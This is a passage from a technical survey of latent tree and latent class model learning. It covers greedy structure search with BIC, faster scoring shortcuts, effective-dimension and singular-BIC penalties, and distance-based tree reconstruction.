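The search can't jump straight to the tree with three questions on each hidden variable. At the first step it has 16 candidates. Fifteen of them put a second hidden variable behind one pair of questions, and each of these also has 15 parameters. The last candidate keeps a single hidden variable but gives it a third state. This adds seven parameters, one for the size of the new class and one for each question, at a cost of 24.2. Suppose that the best pair raises the log-likelihood by 18 and the third state raises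 it by 40:

| Candidate | Parameters | Rise in log-likelihood | Rise in BIC | Rise in BIC per added parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hidden variable | 15 | 18 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| Third state | 20 | 40 | 15.8 | 2.3 |

A search that simply picks the model with the highest BIC will add the third state, and at the next step it may add a fourth for the same reason.

Zhang and Kočka saw this happen in their experiments. In one, the starting model scored −128,684. Adding a state raised the score to −125,185, while adding the best new hidden variable raised it only to −125,569. Their search often kept adding states to the one hidden variable and never introduced a second. Early on, the model fits so badly that almost any extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by more than they increase the BIC penalty, so the search tends to choose the moves that add the most parameters.

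Zhang and Kočka therefore ranked candidates by the rise in BIC divided by the number of added parameters. They compared this to choosing investments by rate of return, since the largest investment often earns the most money but may not be the best use of a limited fund. In their experiment, adding the new hidden variable raised the BIC by 3,115 points for two parameters, or about 1,558 points each. Adding the extra state raised it by 3,499 points, but this would have required at least seven parameters even with just six observed variables, so the rise was at most 500 points per parameter.

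In the six-question example, this ranking selects the second hidden variable. The search can then move a third question to it. Both trees have 15 parameters, so the BIC penalty stays the same and any improvement in fit raises the score. The gain per added parameter is undefined when no parameters are added, so the algorithm accepts such a move immediately. If the move raises the log-likelihood by another 32, the final tree scores 43.1 points more than the starting model, compared with 15.8 for the model with three states.

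The ranking affects only the order in which the search makes its moves. The search never accepts a model with a lower BIC than the current one. Once no addition or relocation improves the score, it switches to deletions, which it ranks by BIC alone. If deletions improve the score, it goes back to additions, and it stops when a whole phase brings no improvement.

### Scoring candidates without refitting them

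Most of the computing time goes into EM, because every candidate has hidden variables and needs its own fit. With n observed variables and at most k states per hidden variable, Zhang's original algorithm evaluates on the order of n⁴k models at every step. Merging the two searches reduced this to the order of n². For 18 observed variables and up to three states, that is roughly 300 models instead of 315,000, ignoring constant factors. In one test the merged search was 22 times faster, but it still ran EM on every candidate.

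Structural EM, which Nir Friedman introduced in 1997, avoids most of these EM runs. It uses the current model to fill in the values of the hidden variables, as fractional memberships, and then scores the candidates on the completed data. The best parameters of each candidate are then simple proportions, so only the highest-scoring candidate needs a new EM run.

A new hidden variable has no values in the completed data, though, because the current model doesn't contain it. Zhang and Kočka got around this by measuring how much dependence is left for the new variable to explain. Suppose that, in the six-question example, 500 people belong to one class, and 300 of them answer yes to the first question and 300 to the second. If the answers were independent within the class, 180 people would say yes to both. Suppose that the actual number is 210. Multiplying each count by the logarithm of its ratio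 to the expected count, and adding up the four combinations of answers, gives

210 ln(210/180) + 90 ln(90/120) + 90 ln(90/120) + 110 ln(110/80) = 15.6

If the answers are independent in the other class, a new variable behind these two questions could add at most 15.6 to the log-likelihood of the completed data. The algorithm calculates this maximum for every pair, divides it by the number of added parameters, and keeps the pair with the highest result. The maximum is half of a standard statistic for testing whether two variables are independent given a third, so in effect the search adds hidden variables where local independence fails most badly.

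The shortcut for adding a state is similar. The algorithm compares how often the neighbours of a hidden variable take each combination of values with how often the current model predicts. A variable with many neighbours has too many combinations to count, so the algorithm adds up the discrepancies for pairs of neighbours instead. Zhang and Kočka found no good shortcut for deleting a state, so each candidate deletion still needs its own fit.

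The search then compares the best candidates from each kind of move using local EM, a reduced version of EM that re-estimates only the probabilities involving the variables affected by the move. It runs full EM once per step, on the winning model, so that the errors from local EM don't accumulate.

These shortcuts can rank candidates in the wrong order, since a new variable with two or three states may not explain all of the leftover dependence. The algorithm can therefore keep the best K candidates for each kind of move instead of just one, though this requires more EM runs.

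### Choosing the number of states

A search that adds states one at a time fits a series of models, each nearly the same as the last. Starting EM from random values each time discards what the previous fit found, so Karčiauskas (2005), in *Learning with Hidden Variables*, proposed reusing the old parameters. His algorithms took the tree as given and learned only the numbers of states and the probabilities.

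To add a state, they split an existing one. A class that contains 40% of the people might become two classes of 20% each. The two classes started with slightly different answer probabilities, because EM would never separate identical classes. Splitting suits cases like the tuberculosis patients, where one state had combined two distinct groups. To remove a state, they merged two classes into one. After either change, EM improved the result.

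Karčiauskas compared these algorithms with others that used standard starting points for EM, on synthetic and real data. Reusing parameters gave better results in most cases, particularly on larger datasets, but it doesn't help if the tree itself is wrong.

Tao Chen, Zhang and colleagues published the full form of EAST (expansion, adjustment and simplification until termination) in 2012. It searches for the tree and the number of states of each hidden variable at the same time. Mourad and colleagues describe three phases: expansion adds hidden variables and states, adjustment relocates nodes, and simplification deletes hidden variables and states. The search repeats these phases until the model stops changing. Expansion ranks candidates by gain per parameter, and the other two phases use BIC itself.

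Dividing the moves this way leaves fewer competing at each step. EAST also relocates nodes during expansion, but only right after adding a hidden variable, when it checks whether other nodes should join the two that the new variable started with. In the six-question example, the third question could therefore move across before the search considered any other additions. For speed, EAST compares candidates using local EM, which holds most of the parameters at their old values, so the candidates' scores use a restricted likelihood.

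### Which score recovers the right tree?

Zhang's 2002 paper compared BIC, AIC, the Cheeseman-Stutz score and held-out likelihood using the same search. The Cheeseman-Stutz score, like BIC, approximates the marginal likelihood. For held-out likelihood, Zhang fitted each candidate to 75% of the data and measured its log-likelihood on the other 25%.

The data came from a tree with three hidden variables, in which every variable had three states and the probabilities were chosen at random. Zhang generated training sets of 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 records, and ran the search on each set with each score. He then tested the 16 resulting models on 5,000 new records. They all predicted these records about as well as the true model did, and the choice of score made little difference.

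The trees differed much more. With 50,000 or 100,000 records, all four scores led to the correct tree. With 5,000 or 10,000, BIC and Cheeseman-Stutz gave trees one or two moves away from it, while those from AIC and held-out likelihood were significantly different. A model can therefore predict well with the wrong hidden variables, so predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether a search has found the right ones.

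None of the scores recovered the correct number of states for all three hidden variables. With 50,000 records, BIC gave them two, three and two states. With 100,000, BIC gave two, three and three, and AIC gave two, four and four. BIC and Cheeseman-Stutz tended to underestimate the number of states, while AIC and held-out likelihood tended to overestimate it. Even with 100,000 records, no score detected the third state of one of the variables.

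In a second experiment, Zhang made the dependencies stronger by giving one value in each conditional distribution a probability of at least 0.6. With BIC or Cheeseman-Stutz, the search now found the correct tree at all four sample sizes. Two of the hidden variables always had the right number of states, and the other did with 100,000 records. AIC and held-out likelihood did worse than before, and failed to recover the tree even from the two largest datasets. These results favour BIC, but both experiments used a single small tree and one or two settings of its probabilities.

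Zhang also ran the search on four real datasets that other researchers had analysed. One dataset had five yes-or-no variables from 7,162 records about rheumatoid arthritis, and earlier work had chosen a latent class model with four classes for it. The search found the same model with BIC, AIC and Cheeseman-Stutz, but not with held-out likelihood.

A dataset on HIV had four binary variables and 428 records. Its original analysts had expected two classes, for the presence and absence of the virus, but that model didn't fit. With the same three scores, the search found a model with two linked binary hidden variables, which fitted well and which another researcher had also reached by a different method. With held-out likelihood, the search found the same tree, but each hidden variable had two extra states and the model fitted poorly. The search also found two binary hidden variables in a third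 dataset, which had 3,398 records.

The fourth dataset had 283 records about housing. Several known models fitted it well, but none resembled a latent tree. Every model the search produced fitted badly, as Zhang had expected. A search over trees always returns a tree, so its result needs a separate check against the data.

### Larger trees and insurance customers

Zhang and Kočka tested the faster algorithm on five trees with 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 observed variables, each with three states. They chose the probabilities at random, but made the dependencies strong by giving every conditional distribution one value with a probability above 0.8. They sampled 10,000 training records and 5,000 test records from each tree. When the algorithm kept only the best candidate for each kind of move, it found some poor models for two of the five trees. When it kept two or three, all the models matched the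 true distribution extremely well, and their structures were identical or very similar to the originals.

They ran a test on real data from the COIL Challenge 2000, a competition based on the records of 5,822 insurance customers. They analysed 42 of the 86 attributes, mostly about which policies each customer held. The best model had 22 hidden variables and took 121 hours to find.

For each type of insurance, the data included both the number of policies and the amount the customer paid. The model had a separate hidden variable for each pair, which isn't surprising, because a customer with no boat policy pays nothing for boat insurance. Higher in the tree, one hidden variable connected everything to do with vehicles and another everything to do with agriculture. Zhang and Kočka conceded that the structure didn't match the insurance business perfectly, but none of the changes they considered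 produced a better model.

Entrants in the competition had to choose 800 customers from a new set of 4,000 and include as many as possible of the 238 who had caravan insurance. Random selection found 42 of them and the winning entry found 121. The latent tree found 110, even though the search had optimised BIC rather than this prediction. A Bayesian network without hidden variables, which Zhang and Kočka learned from the same data, found 83. This suggests the hidden variables captured useful information about the customers, although the comparison involves only one network of each kind.

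### Local optima, cost and guarantees

The search can get stuck because EM stops at a poor fit or because the hill climb reaches a model that no single move improves, although a better one exists further away. To deal with poor fits, Zhang and Kočka started EM from 64 sets of parameter values. They ran one iteration on all of them, dropped the worst 32, ran two iterations on the rest, dropped the worst 16, and continued until one was left. This takes much less computation than running all 64 to the end, but it can discard a start that improves slowly at first.

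Their answer to the other problem was to keep more candidates at each step. On the insurance data, they tried four values of K:

| Candidates kept per kind of move | Hours | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | −52,522 |
| 5 | 99 | −51,625 |
| 10 | 121 | −51,465 |
| 20 | 169 | −51,592 |

Keeping ten candidates instead of one improved the score by 1,057 points, so the quickest search had stopped a long way from the best model found. But keeping 20 gave a lower score than keeping ten. A wider search can take a different route and end at a worse model. Nobody knows how far −51,465 is from the best possible score.

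The method's running times limit its uses. Zhang defended the original algorithm's running time by pointing to his intended application, traditional Chinese medicine, where model quality mattered most and he could assume plenty of data and computing power. Two years later, Zhang and Kočka said their faster version was still too slow for online use, but fast enough for analyses like the insurance one, which can run for days. With hundreds of variables, EAST still has to fit a great many candidate models despite its shortcuts, and Mourad and colleagues considered the computational burden the major drawback of search-based methods.

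There is also no proof that the search recovers the correct tree. Zhang's theorem about penalised scores concerns which model scores highest, not whether a search will reach it. His result about the moves shows that a path to the right shape exists, but the search could stop at a local optimum along the way. Zhang and Kočka based their case for the method on empirical results. It had recovered known trees, or come close, when the data came from a tree and the dependencies were strong. Zhang warned that it might fail on data from models that no latent tree approximates well, as it did with the housing records.

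Mourad and colleagues also question BIC itself because its usual justification doesn't carry over to models with hidden variables. They report that this hasn't seemed to harm the models' quality in practice, so researchers still use it. However, Zhang and Kocka (2004), in *Effective Dimensions of Hierarchical Latent Class Models*, noted evidence that model selection sometimes improves when the penalty counts only the independent directions in which the parameters can change the distribution of the observed variables.

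## 2002–2017: What the penalty should be when variables are hidden

BIC's penalty assumes that the likelihood has a single smooth peak, an assumption that often fails for models with hidden variables. Between 2002 and 2017, researchers worked out what the penalty should be for some of these models. They found that BIC can penalize a hidden variable far too heavily when the data can be explained without it.

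### Deriving BIC

The marginal likelihood, whose logarithm BIC approximates, is an integral over the parameter values θ, weighted by the prior φ(θ):

P(data) = ∫ P(data | θ) φ(θ) dθ

With a large sample, almost all of this integral comes from values close to the best fit, θ̂. Within that small region the prior is nearly constant, and the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic:

ln P(data | θ) ≈ ln P(data | θ̂) − (N/2) (θ − θ̂)ᵀ I (θ − θ̂)

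Here I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the log-likelihood per sample curves in each direction. The likelihood is therefore roughly a bell curve in d dimensions, and its integral has an exact formula:

P(data) ≈ P(data | θ̂) × φ(θ̂) × (2π/N)^(d/2) / √(det I)

This is the Laplace approximation. Its logarithm is the maximised log-likelihood, minus (d/2) ln N, plus terms that don't grow with N. BIC leaves those terms out.

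The formula divides by the square root of the determinant of I, so I must be invertible. If the determinant is zero, the log-likelihood has no curvature in at least one direction. The bell curve then becomes a ridge, which doesn't narrow at the usual rate of 1/√N as data accumulate. BIC's penalty of ½ ln N per parameter comes from narrowing at that rate, so the penalty for a direction along the ridge should be smaller. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, use "singular" for models whose Fisher information matrix can fail to be invertible, and they include all the classical hidden variable models in this class.

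Zhang and Kocka point out that the Laplace approximation also isn't valid when the best fit lies at the edge of the parameter space, where some probability is exactly zero. Allman and colleagues found that the best fit often lies there.

### Empty and duplicate classes

Suppose the three screening tests are unrelated, and each is positive for half of the people tested. A two-class model can describe this in several ways. One class can be empty, in which case its three test probabilities can take any values. Or both classes can have the same test probabilities, and then the prevalence can take any value. All of these settings fit the data equally well, so the likelihood has no single peak.

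These settings form surfaces that cross. If they formed one smooth surface, we could leave out the directions along it and apply the Laplace approximation to the others, but this doesn't work where surfaces meet. Drton and Plummer draw the simplest case, a mixture of two binomial distributions fitted to data from a single binomial. The equally good parameter values form three line segments. On the first, one class is empty; on the second, the other class is empty; and on the third, the two classes are identical. The third segment meets each of the other two, and no quadratic describes the likelihood at those points.

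They also measured the effect on the marginal likelihood. Their model was a mixture of two normal distributions with known variances and three free parameters, two means and a weight. They simulated 200 datasets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100, and plotted twice the difference between the log marginal likelihood and the true distribution's log-likelihood against ln N. BIC predicts a slope of −3. The slope was −2.98 when the data came from two normal distributions, and −1.62 when they came from one, close to the −1.5 that later theory predicts. BIC's penalty was therefore about right when the second component existed, but nearly twice as large as it should have been when there was only one.

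### Counting dimensions instead of parameters

Rusakov and Geiger (2003), in *Automated Analytic Asymptotic Evaluation of the Marginal Likelihood for Latent Models*, distinguish two reasons why BIC fails. Some parameters may be redundant whatever the data, and some data may be singular for the model, as with the unrelated tests. The effective dimension corrects for redundant parameters.

Dan Geiger, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek introduced the effective dimension in 1996 and proposed using it in BIC in place of d, the number of parameters. A model with hidden variables maps its parameters to a table of probabilities for the observed variables. The Jacobian matrix of this map has a row for each table entry and a column for each parameter, and contains the rate at which that entry changes with that parameter. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which the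 table can change. This rank is the same for almost all parameter values, and that value is the effective dimension.

The simplest example in *Dimension Correction for Hierarchical Latent Class Models* (Kočka and Zhang, 2002) has one observed variable with an arrow to one hidden variable. The probabilities of the hidden variable given the observed one don't affect anything observable, so their columns in the Jacobian are all zeros. BIC's penalty still counts these probabilities as free parameters.

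The model with four yes-or-no items and three classes is a less obvious case, with 14 parameters but only 13 dimensions. Kočka and Zhang calculated the rank numerically, but we can also check the dimension by hand. We can group the items into two pairs and arrange the 16 probabilities in a four-by-four matrix, with the answers to one pair as rows and the answers to the other as columns. Each class contributes a matrix of rank one, so three classes give a rank of at most three, and the determinant must be zero. Four items can be split into pairs in three ways, which gives three such equations. But with suitable signs, the three determinants add up to zero for any table, so the third equation follows from the other two. The table has 15 free numbers, and the two independent equations reduce the dimension to 13.

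With 1,000 samples, counting 13 dimensions instead of 14 parameters reduces the penalty by ½ ln 1000, or 3.45. A competing model would have to make the data about 32 times as likely to offset that difference.

Geiger and his colleagues had found only one latent class model with this kind of mismatch, and conjectured that such models were rare. Kočka and Zhang found many more, mostly with few items or many classes. They also gave an upper bound on the effective dimension that is quick to compute. It is the smallest of three numbers: the parameter count, the number of free entries in the table, and the effective dimension of a simpler model that treats the items as two groups. The bound was exact for all but two of the latent class models they checked. One exception was the model with four items and three classes, for which the three numbers are 14, 15 and 14 but the effective dimension is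 below 14.

Larger trees need another approach, because the Jacobian has a row for nearly every combination of answers, which means more than 134 million rows for 27 yes-or-no items. Kočka and Zhang therefore split the tree into latent class models, one for each hidden variable, and treated that variable's neighbours as observed. They proved that the number of surplus parameters in any regular tree is the sum of the surpluses in these small models. One of their examples has five binary observed variables and three hidden variables, with five, three and three states. The three small models have 12, 3 and 3 surplus parameters, so the tree, which has 41 parameters, has an effective dimension of 41 − 18 = 23.

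The correction can change which tree scores best. In one of Zhang and Kocka's experiments, the true tree had two hidden variables with three states each, connected through a third with two states. Each of the first two had three observed children, also with three states. Using BIC on 10,000 records, both of their search algorithms left out the middle variable and linked its neighbours directly. That tree has 44 parameters and the true one has 45. But the two-state variable restricts how its neighbours can depend on each other, so the true tree has an effective dimension of only 43, while the other has 44. The true tree can therefore represent fewer distributions, and its penalty should have been 4.6 points smaller than the other tree's, but BIC made it 4.6 points larger.

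### A penalty that depends on the truth

In the screening example with three tests, the two-class model has seven parameters and an effective dimension of seven, so this correction changes nothing. But BIC is still wrong if the tests are unrelated. Rusakov and Geiger had worked out the right penalty for this kind of model in 2002, in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks*, and published a fuller version in 2005.

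They considered two classes and n binary items, with a prior that is bounded and nowhere close to zero. For three or more items, the penalty takes one of three values. If at least three items differ between the classes, it is ((2n + 1)/2) ln N, the same as BIC's. If exactly two do, it is ((2n − 1)/2) ln N. If all the items are independent, it is only ((n + 1)/2) ln N. For three tests and 200 people, this gives:

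| What is true of the tests | Multiple of ln N | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All three depend on the condition | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| Only two are related | 2.5 | 13.2 |
| All three are unrelated | 2 | 10.6 |

The independence model has three parameters and a penalty of 1.5 ln N. If it is true, adding the hidden variable should therefore increase the penalty by ½ ln N, or 2.6 points, but BIC increases it by 10.6. With more items, the correct increase stays at ½ ln N, while BIC's grows as ((n + 1)/2) ln N, where n is the number of items. For 27 items, BIC's increase is 28 times the correct one.

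The singular cases have measure zero, but Rusakov and Geiger explained why they matter for choosing between the two models. If independence is true, a large sample will fall very close to the singular set, though rarely exactly on it, and the ordinary formula is badly wrong even near the set.

### The learning coefficient

Rusakov and Geiger relied on a theory by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which covers a wide range of singular models. If the true distribution is one that the model can produce, then

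ln P(data) = log-likelihood at the truth − λ ln N + (m − 1) ln ln N + a remainder that stays bounded

λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. To see what they measure, let K(θ) be the average log-likelihood per sample that we lose by using θ instead of the true distribution. With N samples, θ makes the data less likely than the truth does by a factor of roughly e^(−N K(θ)). Only values with K(θ) below about 1/N contribute much to the marginal likelihood. As N grows, the prior probability of this region shrinks in proportion to

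N^(−λ) × (ln N)^(m − 1)

The logarithm of this expression gives the two correction terms. When λ is smaller, more of the parameter space remains consistent with the data.

In an ordinary model K is quadratic, so the region is a ball with radius proportional to 1/√N and volume proportional to N^(−d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, which is BIC's penalty. A simple singular model has two parameters between 0 and 1, with K = θ₁²θ₂² and a uniform prior. The region is then where θ₁θ₂ is less than 1/√N, which happens if either parameter is small enough. For large N its area is about (ln N)/(2√N), so λ = ½ and m = 2. With 1,000 samples, BIC's penalty for the two parameters would be 6.9, but the expansion gives a penalty of only 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5.

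λ can't be greater than d/2 if the prior is smooth and positive. K is zero at the true parameter values and never negative, so close to any of them it grows no faster than a quadratic. The region in which K is below 1/N therefore contains at least a ball with a radius proportional to 1/√N, and so has at least the volume of an ordinary model's region. If k of the parameters can vary freely without changing the distribution, the same argument gives λ ≤ (d − k)/2. For unrelated screening tests, an empty class leaves three of the seven parameters free, so λ is at most 2. This matches Rusakov and Geiger's exact answer.

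Exact values of λ are usually harder to find. Watanabe's method uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry, to rewrite K as a product of powers in new coordinates. The prior also affects λ, which can exceed d/2 if the prior falls to zero at the singular points.

### Singular BIC

Knowing λ for every possible truth isn't yet enough to score a model, because the penalty depends on the true number of classes, which is what we are trying to find. Estimating the truth from the data doesn't help, because λ jumps at the singular points. Even if the tests are unrelated, the best two-class fit will almost always show some small difference between the classes, and λ at that fit will be 3.5 instead of 2.

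Drton and Plummer's solution was to average over the possibilities. Let i be the model we want to score and j any of its submodels, including i itself. They first computed what the marginal likelihood of model i would be, approximately, if the truth were a typical member of j:

Lᵢⱼ = (maximised likelihood of model i) × N^(−λᵢⱼ) × (ln N)^(mᵢⱼ − 1)

The score should be an average of these, with each submodel weighted by its posterior probability. But those probabilities depend on the marginal likelihoods that we are trying to approximate. So Drton and Plummer replaced each unknown marginal likelihood with its own approximation, xᵢ, and required the approximations to agree with one another:

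Σ (xᵢ − Lᵢⱼ) xⱼ = 0, summing over all submodels j of i

They presented this step as a heuristic, not a derivation. The equations have exactly one solution in which every xᵢ is positive, and the singular BIC of model i is ln xᵢ.

With two models, the smaller one has only itself as a submodel, so x₁ = L₁₁, which is its ordinary BIC before taking the logarithm. The larger one then satisfies a quadratic equation:

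x₂² + (x₁ − L₂₂) x₂ − L₂₁x₁ = 0

In the original screening example with 200 people, the two-class model made the results about 1,145 times as likely as the independence model did. If we divide everything by L₁₁, then x₁ = 1 and

L₂₁ = 1145 × 200^(1.5 − 2) = 81

L₂₂ = 1145 × 200^(1.5 − 3.5) = 0.029

The positive solution is x₂ = 8.5, so the model with the hidden variable leads by ln 8.5, or 2.1 points. BIC uses only L₂₂ and wrongly puts that model 3.6 points behind.

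The result depends on the prior for the class sizes. A uniform prior gives a lot of weight to nearly empty classes, so the penalty for a surplus class is small. Drton and Plummer control this with a number φ, the parameter of a Dirichlet distribution over the class sizes. A value of 1 gives the uniform prior, and higher values make nearly empty classes less likely. They don't know the exact learning coefficients of general latent class models, so they use upper bounds, in which each surplus class adds (φ/2) ln N to the penalty. With r binary items, BIC adds ((r + 1)/2) ln N for every class, surplus or not. They suggest a default φ of r/2 or slightly more. In the screening example, φ = 1.5 reduces the hidden variable's lead from 2.1 points to 1.4.

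### How well it chooses

Drton and Plummer tested their criterion on simulated answers to yes-or-no items. For each setting and sample size they generated 100 datasets, and let each criterion choose between one and six classes. The table shows how often it chose the true number:

| Items and true classes | N | BIC | Singular BIC, φ = r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 items, 4 equal classes | 50 | 3 | 85 |
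| 8 items, 4 equal classes | 100 | 53 | 96 |
| 8 items, 4 unequal classes | 300 | 7 | 76 |
| 8 items, 4 unequal classes | 1,000 | 98 | 100 |
| 10 items, 4 unequal classes | 200 | 15 | 84 |
| 15 items, 3 equal classes | 50 | 100 | 82 |

When BIC was wrong, it chose too few classes. *Latent Class Analysis*, part of the sBIC package's documentation, reports a similar simulation with eight items, four equal classes and 50 people. BIC never chose four classes in 100 datasets, and in 38 of them it chose a single class, which means no hidden variable. Singular BIC with φ = 4 chose four classes in 75 of the datasets.

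But in the last row of the table, BIC did better than singular BIC. With 15 items, models with one or two classes fitted so badly that no criterion chose them, and BIC's heavy penalty kept it from choosing too many. Singular BIC chose a fourth class in 18 datasets out of 100. With the uniform prior, φ = 1, it nearly always chose six classes, the most the simulation allowed. So the improvement over BIC depends on choosing φ sensibly, and Drton and Plummer based their advice on φ partly on these simulations.

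Drton, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models*, applied singular BIC to trees of normally distributed variables. They found exact learning coefficients for every tree and every forest (a tree with some links cut). Their rule takes the dimension of the forest that describes the true distribution, adds ½ for each place where a missing link would attach to that forest, and halves the total.

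A tree with four observed variables, two attached to each of two linked hidden variables, has nine dimensions, four for the variances and five for the correlations along the links. If only x₁ and x₂ are actually correlated, the true forest has five dimensions, four for the variances and one for the correlation. The tree has three further links, one between the two hidden variables and one each to x₃ and x₄. Each touches the forest at one end and so adds half a dimension, for a total of 6.5. The penalty is therefore (6.5/2) ln N, or 3.25 ln N, compared with BIC's 4.5 ln N.

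Drton and colleagues first simulated data from a tree with five observed variables, one of them independent of the rest, and compared all 34 possible forests. With 75 samples, singular BIC chose the correct forest more often than any other forest. BIC tended to choose forests with too few links, even with 125 samples. With 10 or 11 variables and randomly chosen forests, singular BIC did better in smaller samples, and BIC did slightly better in very large ones. For this second test, they chose true forests of medium size because the penalties determine the outcome at the extremes. For example, if all the variables are independent, BIC must be right more often because its penalty is heavier.

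Drton and colleagues also analysed daily temperature changes in 37 cities. The two criteria chose almost the same forest, in which the three cities in Washington State were connected only to each other. The only difference was that singular BIC also connected Barbados to the group containing the Bahamas. The researchers considered this link to be on the border between spurious and reasonable.

With 37 variables they couldn't compare every forest, so they fitted one large tree and removed links one at a time. Singular BIC is awkward to use in a larger search because each model's score depends on the fit of all its submodels, whereas a hill climb like EAST can calculate ordinary BIC for each candidate separately. Drton and Plummer suggested averaging only over neighbouring submodels, but left open whether that would work.

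### Estimating the scores by sampling

Watanabe proposed two criteria that can be calculated without knowing λ. They serve different purposes, as BIC and AIC do, but both use samples from the posterior distribution of the parameters, which take more computing than a single best fit.

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the log marginal likelihood by averaging the log-likelihood over a modified posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/ln N. This flattens the posterior, so more of the samples are worse-fitting parameter values, which lower the average log-likelihood by just enough to account for the penalty.

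WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates how well a model will predict new data when its predictions average over the posterior. As Drton and colleagues note, AIC can lose its justification in singular models too, because its penalty of one per parameter may no longer match the difference in fit between old data and new. WAIC instead estimates that difference by calculating how much each data point's log-likelihood varies between posterior samples and adding up these variances. It then subtracts the sum from the fit. A good WAIC is evidence that a model predicts accurately, but Zhang's experiments showed that a model can do so with the wrong hidden variables.

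Drton and Plummer compared WBIC with the penalised scores BIC and singular BIC on a related problem, choosing the rank of a matrix of regression coefficients. The true rank was 5. With 300 samples, singular BIC chose the correct rank in the vast majority of 200 simulations, while BIC almost always chose 3 or 4. WBIC's choices were more spread out. Drton and Plummer cautioned that they had used the default prior from Watanabe's code, and that a better prior would probably have improved WBIC's results.

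### Approximating the marginal likelihood and finding the right model

A criterion can approximate the marginal likelihood poorly and still choose the right number of classes. If a model has too few classes, its log-likelihood falls below that of the true model by an amount proportional to N, which eventually outweighs any penalty that grows like ln N. A model with too many classes gains only a bounded amount of log-likelihood, at least for latent class models, while its extra penalty keeps growing. Both errors therefore disappear in large samples, whether the penalty is 2 ln N or 3.5 ln N.

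A criterion is consistent if its probability of choosing the smallest true model approaches one as N grows. Drton and Plummer cite Christine Keribin's 2000 work for the consistency of BIC in mixture models. For normal mixtures, the theory requires a lower limit on the variances, because otherwise a class can shrink onto a single data point and make the likelihood infinite. Drton and Plummer also proved that singular BIC is consistent under conditions that latent class models satisfy.

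*Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties* (Gassiat and van Handel, 2010) examines how small the penalty can be under a stricter standard: with probability one, the criterion must select the right number of classes for all large enough N. For a fixed family of models, any penalty that grows faster than ln ln N and slower than N is enough. A sufficiently small multiple of ln ln N is not, and neither is AIC's penalty, which doesn't grow with N. BIC's ln N is within the allowed range, but so are √N and (ln N)². Consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer BIC's penalty. The argument for it came from the marginal likelihood, and that argument doesn't hold in singular models.

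The approximation does matter if we want to know how strongly the data support one model over another. Drton and Plummer reanalysed 143 observations of six exchange rates. Earlier researchers had used simulation to compute the posterior probabilities of different numbers of factors for these data. Depending on the prior, two factors had a probability of 88% or 98%, and three factors had most of the rest. Singular BIC came closer to these figures than BIC, which gave two factors too high a probability.

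Consistency also doesn't determine how large a sample is needed. In the screening example, if the results match the true percentages exactly, BIC needs about 330 people to select the model with the hidden condition, while singular BIC with φ = 1.5 needs about 120. The survey *Latent tree models* (2017) also warns that BIC may choose models that are too small. For an investigator with a few hundred records, this is a more serious problem than any that arises in the limit of infinite data.

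For latent trees, BIC can choose the wrong model even with unlimited data. Gassiat and van Handel's results cover sequences of models in which each contains the one before, such as latent class models with more and more classes. Trees with different shapes don't form such a sequence, and a tree with fewer parameters can contain one with more. In Zhang and Kocka's experiment, BIC scored the wrong tree higher by ½ ln N even though both trees fitted equally well, so more data would only have widened the gap. Zhang's earlier theorem about penalised scores doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no model with fewer parameters can give the same distribution as the true one. Replacing the parameter count with the effective dimension reverses the ranking here, but in 2004 Zhang and Kocka noted that nobody had proved either version of BIC consistent for models with hidden variables.

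## 2010–2017: Faster tree building with local stopping rules

The running time of Zhang and Kočka's search grows roughly with the cube of the number of observed variables, so a search with twice as many variables takes about eight times as long. In *Greedy Learning of Binary Latent Trees*, Harmeling and Williams tried it on records of which of 100 words appeared in each of 16,242 newsgroup postings, and it hadn't finished after several days. Choi and colleagues had the same problem with a later program from Zhang's group.

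Faster methods avoid scoring whole trees. Some work out the structure from distances between pairs of variables, some merge variables two at a time, and others grow small clusters until a test fails. Most still use BIC, but only to compare small parts of the model.

### Distances that add along a tree

For normally distributed variables, Choi and colleagues define the information distance between two variables as

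dᵢⱼ = −ln |ρᵢⱼ|

A perfect correlation gives a distance of zero, and weaker correlations give larger distances. Since correlations multiply along the paths of a tree, their logarithms add, and so do the distances.

In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ depend on h₁ with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, x₃ and x₄ depend on h₂ with loadings of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two hidden variables have a correlation of 0.5. The path from x₁ to x₃ has three links, with lengths of 0.22, 0.69 and 0.69. These lengths add up to 1.61, which is −ln 0.20, and 0.20 is the correlation between x₁ and x₃.

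This gives a test for whether two observed variables i and j are siblings, meaning leaves attached to the same hidden variable. The test calculates dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ for every other observed variable k. If i and j are siblings, their paths to k are the same after the first link, so the shared part cancels and the difference doesn't depend on k. For x₁ and x₂, the difference is −0.29 whether k is x₃ or x₄. For x₁ and x₃, it is −1.16 when k is x₂ and 0.22 when k is x₄, so they aren't siblings.

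If the difference equals dᵢⱼ for every k, then every path from i goes through j, so i is a leaf and j is its parent. Observed variables can therefore be internal nodes of the tree, whereas Zhang's models allow them only at the leaves.

Recursive grouping applies this test to every pair and sorts the variables into families. Each family without an observed parent gets a new hidden variable, and the distance from a child to its new parent follows from the distances already known:

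d(x₁, h₁) = ½ (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) = ½ (0.73 + 1.61 − 1.90) = 0.22

This corresponds to the correct loading of 0.8. The parents then replace their children in the set of variables, and the algorithm repeats the test until only one or two variables remain. The algorithm does not need EM or compare candidate models. It recovers any minimal latent tree (one without redundant hidden variables) if the distances are exact.

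The same formula works for binary variables. For discrete variables with more states, a general version uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. It requires all the variables, including the hidden ones, to have the same number of states.

### Starting from a tree without hidden variables

Recursive grouping is slow for trees with long paths. In the worst case, its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of observed variables. CLGrouping reduces the running time by first building a Chow-Liu tree, which is the best-fitting tree that links the observed variables directly. For normally distributed variables, this tree also has the smallest total information distance of any tree linking them directly.

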